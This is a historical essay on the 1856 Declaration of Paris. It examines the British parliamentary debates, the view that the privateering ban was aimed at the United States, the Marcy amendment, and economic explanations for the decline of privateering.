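Parliament first heard of the declaration on 28 April. When Clarendon laid it before the Lords, Lord Brougham asked whether it was "to do away with privateering", and Clarendon said yes, according to Hansard. Few opposed the ban itself. On 22 May Lord Colchester, a Conservative peer, moved that the House regret the other half of the exchange. Hansard shows that even Derby, who called the declaration "the humiliating Clarendon Capitulation of Paris" in that debate, wanted all nations to give up privateering.

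The critics had to show that the right to take enemy goods from neutral ships was worth more than what Britain had received in exchange. Colchester argued that the right shortened wars by letting the stronger navy exhaust its enemy. Without it, a weaker power could move its trade to neutral ships and use all its seamen to crew warships.

Hardwicke tested this against the war with Russia. He calculated that Britain had paid £17 million for Russian produce in two years, and said that many people thought the war would have ended sooner without this trade. He added that some British merchants had lost money because they had expected the government to enforce the old law and had arranged to buy hemp elsewhere.

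Argyll replied that the fleets had blockaded every Russian port as soon as military operations allowed, and that the trade continued overland through Prussia. Derby accepted that the Prussian route was important, since he too complained that Britain could not blockade the Prussian port of Memel. The route weakened Hardwicke's argument, because a Russian owner could escape the old rule by selling his goods to a Prussian before they sailed. The old right would have stopped only part of the £17 million of goods that Britain bought from Russia.

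The critics had a better case when they imagined a war with France. Derby supposed that France laid up its merchant ships, used the crews to man its fleet and sent all its trade to sea under the Prussian or American flag. Britain could not blockade the entire French coast, he said, and its cruisers would have to let the cargoes pass. Argyll answered that if Britain commanded the sea, it would destroy French merchant shipping and blockade French ports. He also doubted that the Americans could carry French trade on a large scale, but he offered little evidence. Since 1854 Britain had used the new rule only in a war with France as its ally, so that experience could not show how the rule would work against France.

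### The cost of keeping the old right

Clarendon argued mainly that Britain could no longer exercise the right, rather than resting his case on its military value. At the start of the war, neutral envoys had asked him almost daily what the navy would do. American merchant tonnage had grown from about one million in 1812, when Britain and the United States went to war, to 5.3 million in 1855. He asked whether the Americans would quietly submit to British searches, and said that if Britain had exercised the right, it would have found itself at war, or close to it, with every other maritime power.

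Clarendon also tried to show that the concession was nothing new. He said that Britain had made 34 treaties with France, Spain, Holland and Portugal between 1654 and 1793, and that all but two had recognised free ships, free goods. Lord Carnarvon replied that countries make treaties to create exceptions, so a long list of exceptions only confirmed the general rule. Derby drew a similar distinction between waiving a right and surrendering it. Clarendon himself admitted that the treaties had often been broken in wartime, "and by none more flagrantly than by ourselves". The treaties prove that earlier ministers were willing to promise such restraint, but they give little evidence of whether Britain could safely exercise it in a major war.

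Earl Grey gave the most useful evidence about how the right had worked. Dr Lushington, the judge of the Admiralty Court, who had practised in the prize courts during the French wars, told him that when a British officer found anything irregular in a neutral ship's papers, the ship went to a British port and often waited a long time for a ruling. If the court released the cargo, the owners received compensation in fewer than one case in 500, and they often had to pay the costs. Yet the system did not stop enemy trade. Grey had read of one neutral who passed off £1.7 million of the Dutch East India Company's goods as his own.

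Grey's evidence weakens Derby's claim that the right was Britain's "right arm" and the idea that it mainly hurt enemies. Honest neutrals suffered much of the harm, while enemy owners could buy false papers. The evidence does not prove that the right was useless, because the risk of capture must still have raised the price of moving enemy goods.

### What Britain received

Clarendon told the Lords that the ban on privateering was "more than an equivalent" for a claim that Britain could not sustain, and that steam had made the ban more valuable. Lord Harrowby, another minister, said that in earlier wars Britain had suffered more from privateers than it had inflicted with them. Derby disagreed, saying that the navy had always protected British trade and that if every nation used privateers, none would gain more or suffer less than Britain.

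Carnarvon raised a more damaging objection. The American president had said during the war that the United States would on no condition give up privateering, so the ban would not apply where Britain might need it most. Harrowby and Argyll answered that a country outside the declaration would not enjoy its protection either, so Britain could still seize enemy goods on American ships. In principle, this limited the British concession to states that had given up privateers. But Britain would have had to search American ships again to enforce it, and Clarendon had wanted to avoid a quarrel over such searches. Derby said the arrangement would make American hostility "more pointed", and nobody in the debate had a good answer.

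The Lords rejected Colchester's motion by 156 votes to 102, counting proxies. Among the peers present the vote was 88 to 56.

Neither side paid much attention to how much freedom the text had left Britain. Piggott thought the failure to define contraband was dangerous for neutrals, because Britain could still claim that a belligerent may draw up its own list and add to it as needed. He also argued that the definition of an effective blockade did not settle Britain's old dispute with continental lawyers. Pitt had said in 1801 that a port was under blockade when ships could not enter safely, even if no squadron physically closed it. British courts could keep applying their earlier decisions to that question.

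These gaps made the concession considerably smaller than Derby believed. Britain could seize many of the enemy's imports by adding them to the list of contraband, but it could not do this with exports, because contraband has to be on its way to an enemy. Britain therefore lost only the power to seize an enemy's exports and non-contraband imports on neutral ships that were not breaking a blockade. That loss mattered little against Russia, but it could have mattered a great deal in a long war with France.

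### Marx and Mill

Marx took the critics' side in 1861. He wrote that England had suspended its most formidable weapons when the war began, and at the end had broken them and "sacrificed the fragments on the altar of peace". He did not believe the humanitarian case, since he saw privateers as the guerrillas of the sea, no more barbarous than irregular fighters on land. He also thought the declaration would leave merchants indifferent to war by making property safer than people. He attributed the lack of protest to the free-traders of the Manchester school, who liked a rule that let English business with the enemy continue on neutral ships.

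In 1856 Clarendon said that armies on land thought it disgraceful to seize the goods of peaceful people, and that navies should follow the same standard. Marx replied that armies requisition private property too. He had a point, and the treaty still let navies capture private property on enemy ships. But he treated privateering as a British weapon, while most of the peers who discussed it saw British merchants as its likely victims.

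Mill made the most careful case against the exchange. In a Commons speech of 1867 (reported in full in Hansard), he called the concession "a national blunder" for which Britain had received "a merely nominal equivalent". He argued that the other powers had given up a weapon in which they were inferior while keeping their superior armies. A naval power could not conquer the Continent, so its ability to ruin an enemy's trade protected smaller states as well as itself. He also expected the new rule to hurt British shipping in a war, because merchants would move their cargoes to neutral ships, British owners would sell their vessels and sailors would follow the work abroad. Mill wanted Britain to withdraw openly and in peacetime, because he thought it dishonest to keep the promise only until a war made it inconvenient.

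Norwood, a shipowner and MP, agreed that the position was dangerous but drew the opposite conclusion. He wanted to protect all private property at sea except contraband. Railways now let a blockaded country trade through its neighbours, he said, and Britain had more ships and cargoes to lose than anyone else.

Stanley, speaking for a Conservative government that included several critics of 1856, defended the exchange with some reluctance. He accepted that Britain had given up a powerful weapon, but argued that the old claims had tended to turn every neutral into an enemy. Britain had since profited as a neutral in the Italian war of 1859 and the war between Prussia and Denmark, he said, and could hardly now refuse the corresponding duties. Withdrawal would also release the other members from their promise, and Britain would probably lose more than anyone if privateering revived. Sir Roundell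 Palmer, a leading lawyer, added that neutral ships had carried much belligerent trade even under the old law, because many escaped search and owners disguised their goods.

Mill was right that the continental powers, in return for the concession, gave up a weapon that few of them expected to use. His complaint that the equivalent was nominal is less convincing, because France and Russia, both likely enemies, had given up the right to license privateers against British trade. The all-or-nothing rule also made the exchange hard to undo. The Commons considered withdrawal again in April 1875, in a debate described in an American diplomat's report published by the Office of the Historian. One speaker compared letters of marque and the right of search to a bull's two horns and said England should not agree to fight without them. The House set the proposal aside by 261 votes to 36.

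## The United States as the target of the ban, and how closed ports made it work

The historian Jan Lemnitzer argues that British ministers aimed the ban at the United States. *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'* describes privateering as the "linchpin" of American strategy for a war with Britain, and the ban as Britain's way of removing it. Mill, by contrast, thought Britain had received almost nothing for its concession because the continental powers rarely used privateers.

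According to Lemnitzer's *Catching Brother Jonathan in the Trap which He Laid for Us* (2014), the United States was using the law of the sea to try to split the alliance between Britain and France, and by 1856 an Anglo-American war seemed imminent. The British government began to consider granting neutral rights permanently if the Americans accepted a ban on privateering. It told the French, who then proposed a treaty for all the powers at the congress. In the paper's title, "Brother Jonathan" is a nickname for the United States, and the trap is presumably the American campaign for neutral rights. If Lemnitzer is right, the ban that Walewski proposed on 8 April, and that Clarendon then demanded, was originally a British idea.

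### A large merchant fleet and a small navy

*Power, Law, and the End of Privateering*, Hattendorf's (2015) review of Lemnitzer's book, describes Britain and the United States as having the world's two largest merchant fleets. The American navy was small and weak, but merchant ships were easy to convert into privateers, so Hattendorf calls them collectively the country's main strategic weapon. President Franklin Pierce told Congress in December 1854 that the leading European navy was at least ten times the size of the American one, although the two countries had nearly equal foreign trade.

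American privateers had already hurt British trade in the war of 1812–15. By the usual count, they took about 1,300 British merchant ships, several times as many as the American navy did. The privateers did not win the war, and the British recaptured many of the prizes. In *American Foreign Policy and the Maritime Declaration of Paris (1856)*, Yeneroğlu and Budak (2024) judge that blockading American ports served Britain better than sending out its own privateers. They add that Britain had more to lose from other countries' privateers as its trade grew.

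American governments had reached a similar view of their interests much earlier. In 1785 the United States and Prussia agreed not to commission privateers against each other. According to Crawford, when the treaty came up for renewal in 1797, Secretary of State Timothy Pickering told John Quincy Adams to leave that promise out. Pickering's reason was that a country with a small navy and many merchant ships had no better way to hurt an enemy at sea.

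Both sides in the Lords debate of May 1856 took the threat from American privateers seriously. Lord Albemarle, who supported the declaration, recalled that France had refused to pay the United States an indemnity in the 1830s. He was certain that American warships and privateers would have swept French commerce from the ocean if Britain had not mediated the dispute. Lord Hardwicke, who opposed the declaration, called privateering "the chief portion" of the American system of defence and was sure that the Americans would never give it up (Hansard reports both speeches).

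They may have overestimated it. Benjamin Franklin calculated in 1782 that privateering stopped being profitable once the enemy armed its merchant ships and sailed them in convoys. But convoys take warships away from other work and delay trade, so even unprofitable privateers could have harmed Britain.

### Russian commissions for American sailors

The Crimean War gave ministers a more immediate reason to worry about American ships. In February 1854 the French government learned that the tsar was seeking American consent to issue letters of marque to United States citizens, and passed the news to London. Russia expected the allies to blockade its coast, and American privateers would have given it a raiding force that could fit out across the Atlantic.

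Piggott prints the diplomatic correspondence that followed. On 22 March John Mason, the American minister in Paris, reported that the allies were more apprehensive about this than about anything else. He had told them that his government would find it hard to stop such ships, because the coast was very long and officials could not learn of every vessel fitting out unless the public wanted to help. If the allies treated neutral trade fairly, he argued, merchants would have a profitable business to protect and would help enforce the law. He also thought the danger of the service and the difficulty of getting prizes through a court would deter sailors.

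Mason had an interest in saying this, because his government wanted fair treatment of neutral trade. Still, his argument gave Britain a practical reason to make the wartime concession on neutral cargo.

Clarendon also looked for a legal remedy. That March he praised American treaties in which each country agreed to punish its own citizens as pirates if they took a commission to attack the other. James Buchanan, the American minister in London, concluded that Clarendon wanted a treaty of this kind. William Marcy, the secretary of state, wrote in April that he did not think the president would allow such a clause in any new agreement. But in a note that Clarendon later read to the Lords, Marcy promised to enforce the existing American laws against equipping privateers or accepting foreign commissions.

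Piggott found no record of any American who accepted a Russian commission. The episode therefore shows what ministers feared rather than what American privateers could do. It also shows that Britain's safety had depended partly on the American government's goodwill, which would disappear in a war between the two countries.

### The quarrel of 1855–56

That goodwill was already fading. British agents had been recruiting men in the United States for the war against Russia, and the US government considered this a violation of its neutrality. British ministers answered that they had never intended to enlist anyone on American soil. The two governments were also arguing over British claims in Central America. In May 1856, about six weeks after the delegates signed the declaration, the United States dismissed the British minister in Washington, John Crampton.

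The timing supports Lemnitzer, but ministers' statements support him less clearly. Clarendon told the Lords that abolishing privateering would be "of the utmost advantage to a commercial community like that of England", because even a small steam privateer could catch sailing merchantmen. He did not say whose privateers he had in mind, and he mentioned the United States mainly as a neutral that would not let Britain search its ships. He was trying to settle a dangerous quarrel with the Americans at the time, so he had good reason not to describe the treaty as a measure against them.

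His private letter to Lord Shaftesbury in March 1854 shows that he also disliked privateering in itself. The letter does not explain why the Cabinet was willing to make concessions for a permanent ban two years later, when the war was over and the wartime arrangement could have lapsed.

### Why privateers needed foreign ports

The declaration bound only its members, so an American privateer could attack British ships as lawfully after 1856 as before. The ban could hurt a non-member such as the United States only by making privateering harder to carry on.

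Suppose a privateer leaves Baltimore with 100 men to hunt for British ships in the English Channel. It captures a merchant ship and puts ten men aboard to sail it to port. If a French harbour admits the prize, those men can rejoin their ship within days, and the privateer's owners may be able to sell the cargo nearby once a court has approved the capture. The privateer can also repair storm damage and buy food and water there.

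If every European harbour is closed to the prize, it has to cross the Atlantic. The British then have several weeks to retake it, and the ten men sailing it are gone for the rest of the cruise. After five captures the privateer has lost half its crew. It could burn its prizes instead, but then it would have nothing to sell. A navy can burn prizes because the government pays its sailors, but a privateer's investors would lose their money.

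Earlier wars had shown how much privateers depended on ports. While Franklin was American minister to France, he commissioned three privateers, which sailed from French harbours against British trade. During the Napoleonic Wars, neutrals closed their ports to French privateers while the British blockaded France's own ports. According to Yeneroğlu and Budak, privateering then stopped being an effective part of the French war effort. In the United States too, a committee of Baltimore citizens, alarmed by raiders sailing for the new Latin American governments, asked Congress in 1820 to restrict the ports those ships could enter.

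Sweden and Denmark had closed their ports to privateers and nearly all prizes in January 1854. According to one report that reached the British, Russia had asked to bring its prizes into Karlskrona, the Swedish naval port, and into Slite on Gotland if necessary. Other reports gave different versions of the Russian demands, but Sweden refused them. An American with a Russian commission would have found it very hard to get a prize from the Baltic to a court, which was one of the difficulties Mason described.

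Lemnitzer argues that the declaration ended privateering by extending this exclusion to most of the world's ports. Its four articles do not mention harbours, and Orlov had stated that Russia would not defend the ban against states outside the treaty, so a member could admit an American privateer without clearly breaking its promise. But members had little reason to do so. They had given up their own privateers, so they no longer needed other countries to admit theirs, and opening a harbour to American prizes would have provoked Britain.

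The first serious test was the American Civil War, which Lemnitzer (2014), in *The Declaration of Paris and the American Civil War*, calls the first major war fought under the declaration's rules, although neither side had signed. The Confederacy issued letters of marque in 1861. In June Britain barred both sides from bringing prizes into its ports, and other maritime powers imposed similar restrictions. Confederate privateering faded within about a year, and the Confederate government relied increasingly on commissioned warships, which burned many of the ships they caught.

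Confederate privateers could not easily sell prizes abroad, because foreign ports were closed to them, or bring them home, because the Union navy was blockading the Confederacy's harbours. To hinder American privateers in the same way, Britain would have needed both a blockade of the American coast and neutrals willing to refuse American prizes.

### Why any state could join

A treaty limited to the seven signatories would have left too many harbours open to privateers. Those attacking British trade with South America or Asia could have used Portuguese islands in the Atlantic, Danish and Dutch ports in the Caribbean, or harbours in Brazil and Chile. The powers therefore let any state join by sending a note, without negotiating new terms. Portugal, Denmark, the Netherlands, Brazil and Chile all joined this way.

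The number of members is a poor measure of how far the Declaration closed ports to privateers. Landlocked members had no harbours to close, while Portugal's accession covered Lisbon, the Azores and Cape Verde. Spain and Mexico refused to give up privateering, which left a considerable gap because Havana and the Mexican Gulf ports were close to the United States and to British trade in the Caribbean. Both countries were free to turn American privateers away, but they had not promised to abolish privateering.

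A weak state that wanted the declaration's cargo rules also had to accept its ban on privateering, so Britain did not need to persuade Brazil or Denmark to act against the United States. Each could join to protect its own trade, and doing so would make a long American privateering cruise more difficult.

The Americans had tried the same method first. Crawford notes that Marcy's 1854 treaty with Russia let other countries join by a simple declaration. The Declaration of Paris barred its members from signing such treaties, and Marcy complained that it interfered with this project.

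Lemnitzer's chapter *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'* describes the aim as first isolating the Americans and then forcing them to accept abolition. The isolation largely succeeded, and a speaker in the Commons said in 1862 that nearly every power except the United States had joined (Hansard). The attempt to force acceptance failed because the United States had an argument against the ban that many of the treaty's members found convincing.

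### Pierce's argument and the Marcy amendment

Pierce had given that argument in his annual message to Congress in December 1854, after the king of Prussia suggested that all countries renounce privateers. He compared the proposal to asking a country not to accept volunteers in a war on land. The United States did not want a large permanent navy, which he considered a burden on taxpayers and a danger to liberty. In wartime it would depend on private ships, as it depended on volunteer soldiers.

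Crawford thinks Pierce's main contribution was to explain how privateering was connected with naval captures. Even if Britain and the United States made the same promise to give up privateers, the Royal Navy could still hunt American merchant ships with about ten times as many vessels as the Americans could send against British ones. Pierce also pointed out that the proposal was presented as protecting the property of peaceful people but left navies free to take it. He offered to give up privateers if navies also stopped seizing such property.

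Marcy developed this argument in his reply to the declaration in July 1856. Critics said the hope of prizes made privateersmen greedy. Marcy answered that governments offered naval officers and sailors the same reward. He proposed adding to the first article that private property at sea, except contraband, "shall be exempted from seizure by public armed vessels of the other belligerent". This addition is known as the Marcy amendment.

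The effect on a war between Britain and the United States would have been considerable:

| Rule in force | Threat to British merchant ships | Threat to American merchant ships |
|---|---|---|
| Old law | small American navy and many privateers | large British navy and privateers |
| Declaration, if the United States joined | small American navy | large British navy |
| Declaration with the Marcy amendment | capture only for contraband or breaking a blockade | capture only for contraband or breaking a blockade |

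The American argument was self-interested but sound. A ban on privateers alone would have disarmed the country with the weaker navy much more than its opponent. The amendment would have treated merchant ships on both sides alike, though Britain would still have been better able to blockade ports.

The proposal also predated the quarrel of 1856. In 1823 John Quincy Adams, then secretary of state, tried to persuade Britain, France and Russia to end captures by both privateers and warships. France and Russia were sympathetic but would not agree without Britain, and the talks with Britain failed. Many Americans sincerely believed that merchants should be safe in wartime, and their governments also saw that this principle suited a country with a large merchant fleet and a small navy.

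### Why the amendment failed

Crawford lists France, Prussia, the Netherlands and Italy among the countries that favoured Marcy's proposal. Merchants in the German port of Bremen campaigned for it, and Hattendorf writes that their efforts nearly isolated Britain. The Americans were now using a more generous rule to separate Britain from its fellow signatories, much as Britain had used the cargo rules to separate the United States from other neutrals.

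British governments resisted the amendment because it would have removed the power they had been most careful to keep, that of capturing enemy merchant ships. The Duke of Argyll had told the Lords in May 1856 that losing the right to seize enemy cargoes on neutral ships mattered little while the navy could still attack the enemy's own merchant ships. He argued that an enemy's naval strength depended on those ships and their crews, so capturing them was the best way to shorten a war. Under Marcy's rule, Britain could have captured them only if they carried contraband or tried to break a blockade.

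In July 1857 the government confirmed to the Commons that the Americans would accept all four principles, including the end of privateering, if private property at sea became safe from capture (Hansard). Britain could therefore have obtained American agreement to the ban, but it preferred to keep the navy's right to seize enemy merchant ships. This is strong evidence that making war less destructive was not the ministers' main aim. They wanted to remove the danger from privateers without giving up their own fleet's power to do the same.

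The Americans also helped to end the negotiation. Buchanan became president in March 1857 and suspended the talks because the amendment would not protect American trade from a commercial blockade. Marcy's proposal still remained official policy until the Hague conference of 1907. By then the naval writer Alfred Thayer Mahan was urging the government to abandon it, arguing that what had been expedient for a weak country "is not expedient to our strength today".

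In 1861 Secretary of State William Seward offered to join the declaration without the Marcy amendment, hoping that its members would help stop Confederate privateers. He withdrew the offer when Britain said that American membership would not affect its treatment of the Civil War, which strongly suggests that he had acted from changing interests rather than a fixed principle.

### Which documents support Lemnitzer

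Piggott, by contrast, thought ministers abandoned the old cargo rule because they feared offending the Americans. He also called the declaration "the product of temperament", and blamed free-traders, pacifists and radicals who had decided that Britain was wrong in its old disputes with neutrals. He could not learn from the biographies of the period who had converted Clarendon, but guessed it was Thomas Milner Gibson and Sir William Molesworth.

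Fear of offending the Americans helps to explain the concession on cargo, but not the ban. In April 1854 Marcy had offered to make "free ships, free goods" permanent without any promise about privateers, and a government that mainly wanted to please Washington could have accepted. In August 1855 Sir Charles Wood, the head of the Admiralty, said he was not aware of an American proposal of this kind and that the government had not given it general consideration. Lord Carnarvon reminded the Lords of this answer the following May. By then Britain had signed a treaty containing the ban that Pierce had publicly rejected in 1854.

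Other historians have looked for the cause elsewhere. William Malkin, in an archival study of 1927, concentrated on the diplomacy behind the treaty and the difficulty of returning to the old rule after the war. Bernard Semmel, in a book of 1986, placed the treaty in a longer conflict between liberal ideas about trade and the demands of naval strategy. Lemnitzer's *Introduction* (2014) cites both works. C. I. Hamilton, writing in 1982, emphasised the naval relationship between Britain and France.

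The Lords debate offers some support for both explanations. Argyll said the opposition knew its motion would fail in the Commons, where the commercial classes had more influence, which fits Semmel's emphasis on liberal trade. Clarendon said that putting British and French law on the same footing gave "an additional security" to the alliance, which fits Hamilton's explanation. But free-traders would have accepted the neutral rule without a ban, and France, which gained most from the rule, probably would have too. Neither explanation shows why Britain made the ban a condition.

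A more recent book, *Trade in War*, gives a narrower reason for the wartime concession of 1854. Late ice in the Baltic had stranded paid-for French goods in Russian ports, and France needed neutral ships to bring them out. This may have made the French more insistent, though the book also reports that France took only about 7 per cent of Russia's exports and that its commerce minister expected little harm from a break in trade. The stranded cargoes cannot explain a permanent treaty signed after the war.

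The best evidence of British motives should be in the private letters that Clarendon and Palmerston exchanged before 8 April 1856, their messages to the French, and the secret despatch of 13 April. Speeches and official minutes are less useful because ministers knew that the Americans would read them. If the letters show ministers linking the ban to a possible American war before Walewski made his proposal, they support Lemnitzer against both Piggott and those who see the treaty mainly as a settlement with France. Lemnitzer used British, French and American archives, and the phrase about catching Brother Jonathan suggests that at least one person involved saw the treaty as aimed at the United States.

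Lemnitzer's explanation of the ban is therefore the most convincing, but it leaves unclear why Britain signed without the United States. By his own account, Britain first considered the bargain on condition that the Americans accepted the end of privateering. Ministers may have expected isolation to make the United States join later, or thought that protection from French and Russian privateers was worth having anyway.

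## Whether steam navies had made privateers obsolete

Lemnitzer assumes that privateers could still do serious harm in 1856. A common alternative explanation is that professional steam navies had already made them obsolete, so the powers at Paris gave up a weapon that no longer worked.

This alternative combines two separate claims, that strong naval states no longer needed their own privateers and that privateers no longer threatened anyone's trade. A country could have no use for privateers while its merchants still had good reason to fear them, which is roughly how British ministers described Britain's position.

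### The case for obsolescence

Privateering had depended on owners being able to turn trading ships into raiders easily. A few extra cannon and men were enough to capture small prizes, according to *Privateers! Their History and Future* (Tabarrok and Nowrasteh 2015). When the United States declared war on Britain in June 1812, its navy had eight seaworthy ships. Baltimore investors obtained a commission for the *Comet* 11 days later, and the ship took its first prize within six weeks of the declaration. Fitting out a typical privateer cost about $25,000, not counting advances on wages.

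By the 1850s navies were building steam warships with screw propellers and guns that fired explosive shells. A converted merchant ship was unlikely to survive a fight with one. A sailing privateer also found it harder to escape, because a steamer could chase it in a calm or straight into the wind.

Steam also made ships depend on coal. Britain had plenty at home and could store it at naval stations overseas. A privateer far from home had to buy coal in foreign ports, whose governments could refuse to sell it.

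The financial argument predates steam. Tabarrok and Nowrasteh think governments turned to privateers because they were bad at collecting taxes. A navy cost money even in peacetime, while privateers always cost the state very little. Even the Royal Navy relied partly on customs duties it collected itself and on Navy Bills, short-term notes that began to earn interest after six months. Once states could raise enough tax to maintain a large permanent fleet, the savings from privateering mattered less.

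Regular navies were also becoming better at keeping trained crews. From 1853 the Royal Navy let seamen sign on for ten years. Earl Grey told the Lords in May 1856 that Britain had just produced the largest naval force the world had seen, and had done so without impressment, the practice of forcing merchant seamen into the navy (Hansard). An admiral could order career officers to spend months blockading a port or escorting merchant ships. Privateers were of little use for either job because they preferred to hunt alone and were hard to supervise (Hillmann and Gathmann 2010, draft of *Overseas Trade and the Decline of Privateering*).

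These arguments explain why a rich naval power would prefer warships to privateers, but they are less useful for judging whether privateers could still do damage. Even in the age of sail, privateers were poorly equipped to attack warships. They made their money by finding weakly defended merchant ships and avoiding the navy, so a steam warship's guns mattered only if the warship could find the privateers. Tabarrok and Nowrasteh use the example of an attack submarine to show how far military technology had moved beyond the reach of private investors, which is convincing for the twentieth century but not for 1856.

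### How British privateering declined under sail

The best quantitative evidence covers only Britain and ends well before the age of steam. Hillmann and Gathmann took a ten per cent random sample of the letters of marque that the British Admiralty court granted between 1689 and 1815, which gave them 2,483 privateering cruises. They combined this sample with court records of prizes and figures for trade and naval strength. Their counts include armed traders that held letters of marque as well as ships that sailed mainly to capture prizes.

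| War years | British privateers | Privateers per 100 merchant ships | Prizes per privateer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1702–13 | 1,343 | 41 | 0.88 |
| 1739–48 | 1,191 | 17 | 0.34 |
| 1756–63 | 1,679 | 23 | 0.23 |
| 1775–83 | 2,676 | 36 | 0.49 |
| 1793–1802 | 1,795 | 18 | 0.12 |
| 1803–15 | 1,810 | 9 | 0.10 |

More British ships went privateering in the American War of Independence than in any other war of the period, and the lasting decline came afterwards. The number of privateers fell by only about a third, so part of the drop from 36 to 9 per 100 merchant ships reflects the growth of the merchant fleet. But the number of ships that sailed mainly to capture prizes fell much further. By the draft's estimate, which classifies ships by their size and crew, it fell from 805 in the American war to 175 in the war of 1803–15.

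Hillmann and Gathmann explain the decline of privateering by opportunity cost, meaning the trading profit a merchant gave up by sending a ship to hunt for prizes. British overseas trade grew rapidly after 1783, while French trade collapsed during the Revolution. Trade therefore became a better investment, and there were fewer French ships to capture. Ten privateers could expect to take about five prizes between them in the American Revolutionary War, but only one in the last war against Napoleon.

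The records of merchants in Bristol, one of the main privateering ports, fit this explanation. Of 96 leading merchants trading before 1780, 80 took out letters of marque at some point. Of the 15 who started trading later, nine did. The second group is small, but a larger set of Bristol slave traders shows a similar fall. Merchants who gave up privateering usually kept trading.

It is harder to say how much of the decline was due to the navy. The draft attributes 54 per cent of the fall after 1783 to changes in British and French trade and 16 per cent to the growth of the Royal Navy, but both figures are predicted numbers of privateers mislabelled as percentages. Multiplying the draft's estimates by the changes in trade gives a drop of about 54 privateers, which is more than the whole decline it reports, from 80 to 40. The estimated effect of trade is still more than three times that of the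 navy, but the two are difficult to separate. The draft finds that after 1749 enemies captured fewer British slave ships when the Royal Navy was larger, so the navy probably helped to make trade more profitable.

Hillmann and Gathmann (2011) put their finding more cautiously in the abstract of the published article, where they conclude that the decline of privateering had "as much to do with an expanding maritime ..." as with rising naval power.

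In either version, steam cannot have caused the decline, because the data end in 1815, before any navy had steam warships at sea. The study also leaves the timing of the ban unexplained. British merchants had largely lost interest in privateering forty years before the Congress of Paris, so Britain could have given it up with little loss a generation earlier.

Britain's decision to license no privateers against Russia in 1854 is also weak evidence about whether steam had made privateers obsolete. Russians owned so little of the cargo at sea that few investors would have found it worth fitting out a ship to capture it.

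### Why American owners might have chosen differently

The same reasoning points to a different result for the United States. Hillmann and Gathmann found that more British ships went privateering when the enemy's trade was large, and fewer when British merchants had good business. In a war between Britain and the United States, a British blockade would have left many American ships without cargo. Their owners would have lost little by arming them as privateers, and they would have had more British merchant ships to hunt than ever.

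Something similar had happened in 1812, when British privateering was already in decline. The *Comet* earned its owners about $220,000 from prizes, ransoms and cargo during the war. One prize, the *Hopewell*, paid an able seaman $210.78, or about seven months' ordinary wages. Many cruises earned nothing, but profits like these could attract owners and sailors who had no other work.

According to Ross (2012), the early United States relied mainly on its navy against France in 1798–1800 and against the Barbary states of North Africa, but used privateers more heavily against Britain in 1812. He describes the choice as one between a versatile but expensive navy and inflexible privateers that cost the government little. Britain had thousands of merchant ships worth capturing, but the Barbary states had few, so investors had little reason to send privateers against them. An American government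 could therefore have had good reasons to build a navy and still have wanted privateers for a war with Britain.

### Naval rivals, prize money and supervision

Economists who study privateering disagree about why governments stopped using it. Anderson and Gifford (1991) argue in *Privateering and the Private Production of Naval Power* that it was an effective and cheap way to wage war, and that it disappeared at least partly for political reasons. Professional navies saw privateers as competitors for their missions and budgets, and Anderson and Gifford think this hostility led to the legal abolition of privateering.

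Navies had reason to resent privateers, which competed with them for sailors. In 1744, 1757 and 1781, between 11 and 14 per cent of Britain's maritime workforce served on privateers. But Hillmann and Gathmann found little sign that the navy pushed privateers out of the labour market. The number of seamen in the Royal Navy for every one on a merchant ship or privateer peaked at 2.12 in the Seven Years' War, then fell to 1.71 in the American war, rose to 1.96 in the next war and fell to 1.12 in the war of 1803–15. This evidence about recruitment does not rule out lobbying, but Hillmann and Gathmann also found little conclusive evidence that lobbying had much effect on privateering.

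The politics of 1856 also fit the theory badly, because naval officers protecting their own interests would hardly have chosen this treaty. It banned privateering but also reduced the navy's income from prizes, since British warships could no longer take enemy goods from neutral ships. Lord Hardwicke complained that Britain had always encouraged its sailors with prize money, and that in a war with France under the new rule there would be hardly any to win. Lord Colchester, a naval officer who moved the resolution against the treaty, had no objection to abolishing privateering, but he thought the navy had lost something much more valuable.

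Regular pay distinguished naval crews from privateersmen more clearly than prize money did, because a government could send paid sailors on duties that earned no prizes.

Tabarrok (2007), in *The Rise, Fall, and Rise Again of Privateers*, argues instead that American privateers fell into disuse because the federal government made their performance hard to monitor. The older system had made monitoring fairly easy. In 1812 a privateer's owners had to post a bond of $5,000 for a crew of fewer than 150 men, or $10,000 for a larger one, and could lose it if the ship broke the rules. Two guarantors with no financial stake in the ship had to back each bond. Crews on ships that sailed only for prizes received no wages and depended on their shares. Prize courts also let the government check what privateers had captured.

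This system worked less well when no prize reached a court. A privateer could release a captured ship in return for a ransom bond, a written promise that the ship's owners would pay later. The *Comet*'s captain did this at least four times, for $5,000 each. Ransom saved him from sending sailors away to take the captured ship into port, but it also made captures easier to hide. Britain restricted the practice from 1744 and had outlawed it by the end of the American Revolutionary War. British merchants still paid ransoms to American privateers in 1812, because foreign courts would enforce the bonds.

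An American privateer in 1856 might have got around the closed ports by ransoming captured ships back to their owners. But collecting a ransom required a court that would make the British owners pay, and courts in countries that had just abolished privateering would have been unlikely to do so.

Tabarrok's explanation concerns how one government managed its contractors. It may help explain why Americans stopped using privateers, but it cannot explain why seven European governments banned them in 1856.

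American practice changed long after the treaty. The legal historian Nicholas Parrillo, in *The De-Privatization of American Warfare* (2007), connects the end of American privateering with the country's shift, late in the nineteenth century, from a small navy to the large one of a great power. Tabarrok and Nowrasteh likewise say that American hostility to permanent armed forces faded. The dates support this. Congress authorised letters of marque in 1863, although President Lincoln issued none, and the government did not announce that it would do without privateers until the war with Spain in 1898. In 1856 the American government still opposed a large permanent navy, so the navy that supposedly made privateers unnecessary came decades after the ban.

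### What Clarendon said about steam

In the Lords debate of 22 May 1856, only Lord Clarendon discussed the effect of steam on privateering, and he thought it had made privateers more dangerous. If contemporaries had thought steam made privateers harmless, the opposition had an obvious reason to say so, because it was trying to show that Britain had received nothing worth having from the treaty.

He based his argument on the relative speeds of privateers and merchant ships. When both depended on the wind, they were "comparatively upon a footing of equality", and a faster merchant ship could get away. But most British trade still went in sailing ships, which he said would be "absolutely at the mercy" of a steam privateer, "however small".

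He was right about the merchant fleet. In 1855 steamers made up less than a tenth of British-registered tonnage. Their share of the trade was somewhat larger because they could make more voyages in a year, but most cargoes still travelled under sail. A steamer with one or two guns could overtake a sailing merchant ship in light winds and force it to surrender.

Clarendon was defending himself against a motion of censure, so he had a reason to exaggerate what he had won. Lord Derby had the opposite incentive, but he did not deny the danger from steam. He trusted the navy to protect trade, as it had before. He also doubted that any navy could blockade 2,000 miles of American coast in all weathers. He was discussing how to stop American trade, but privateers could also have slipped through a blockade that failed to stop merchant ships.

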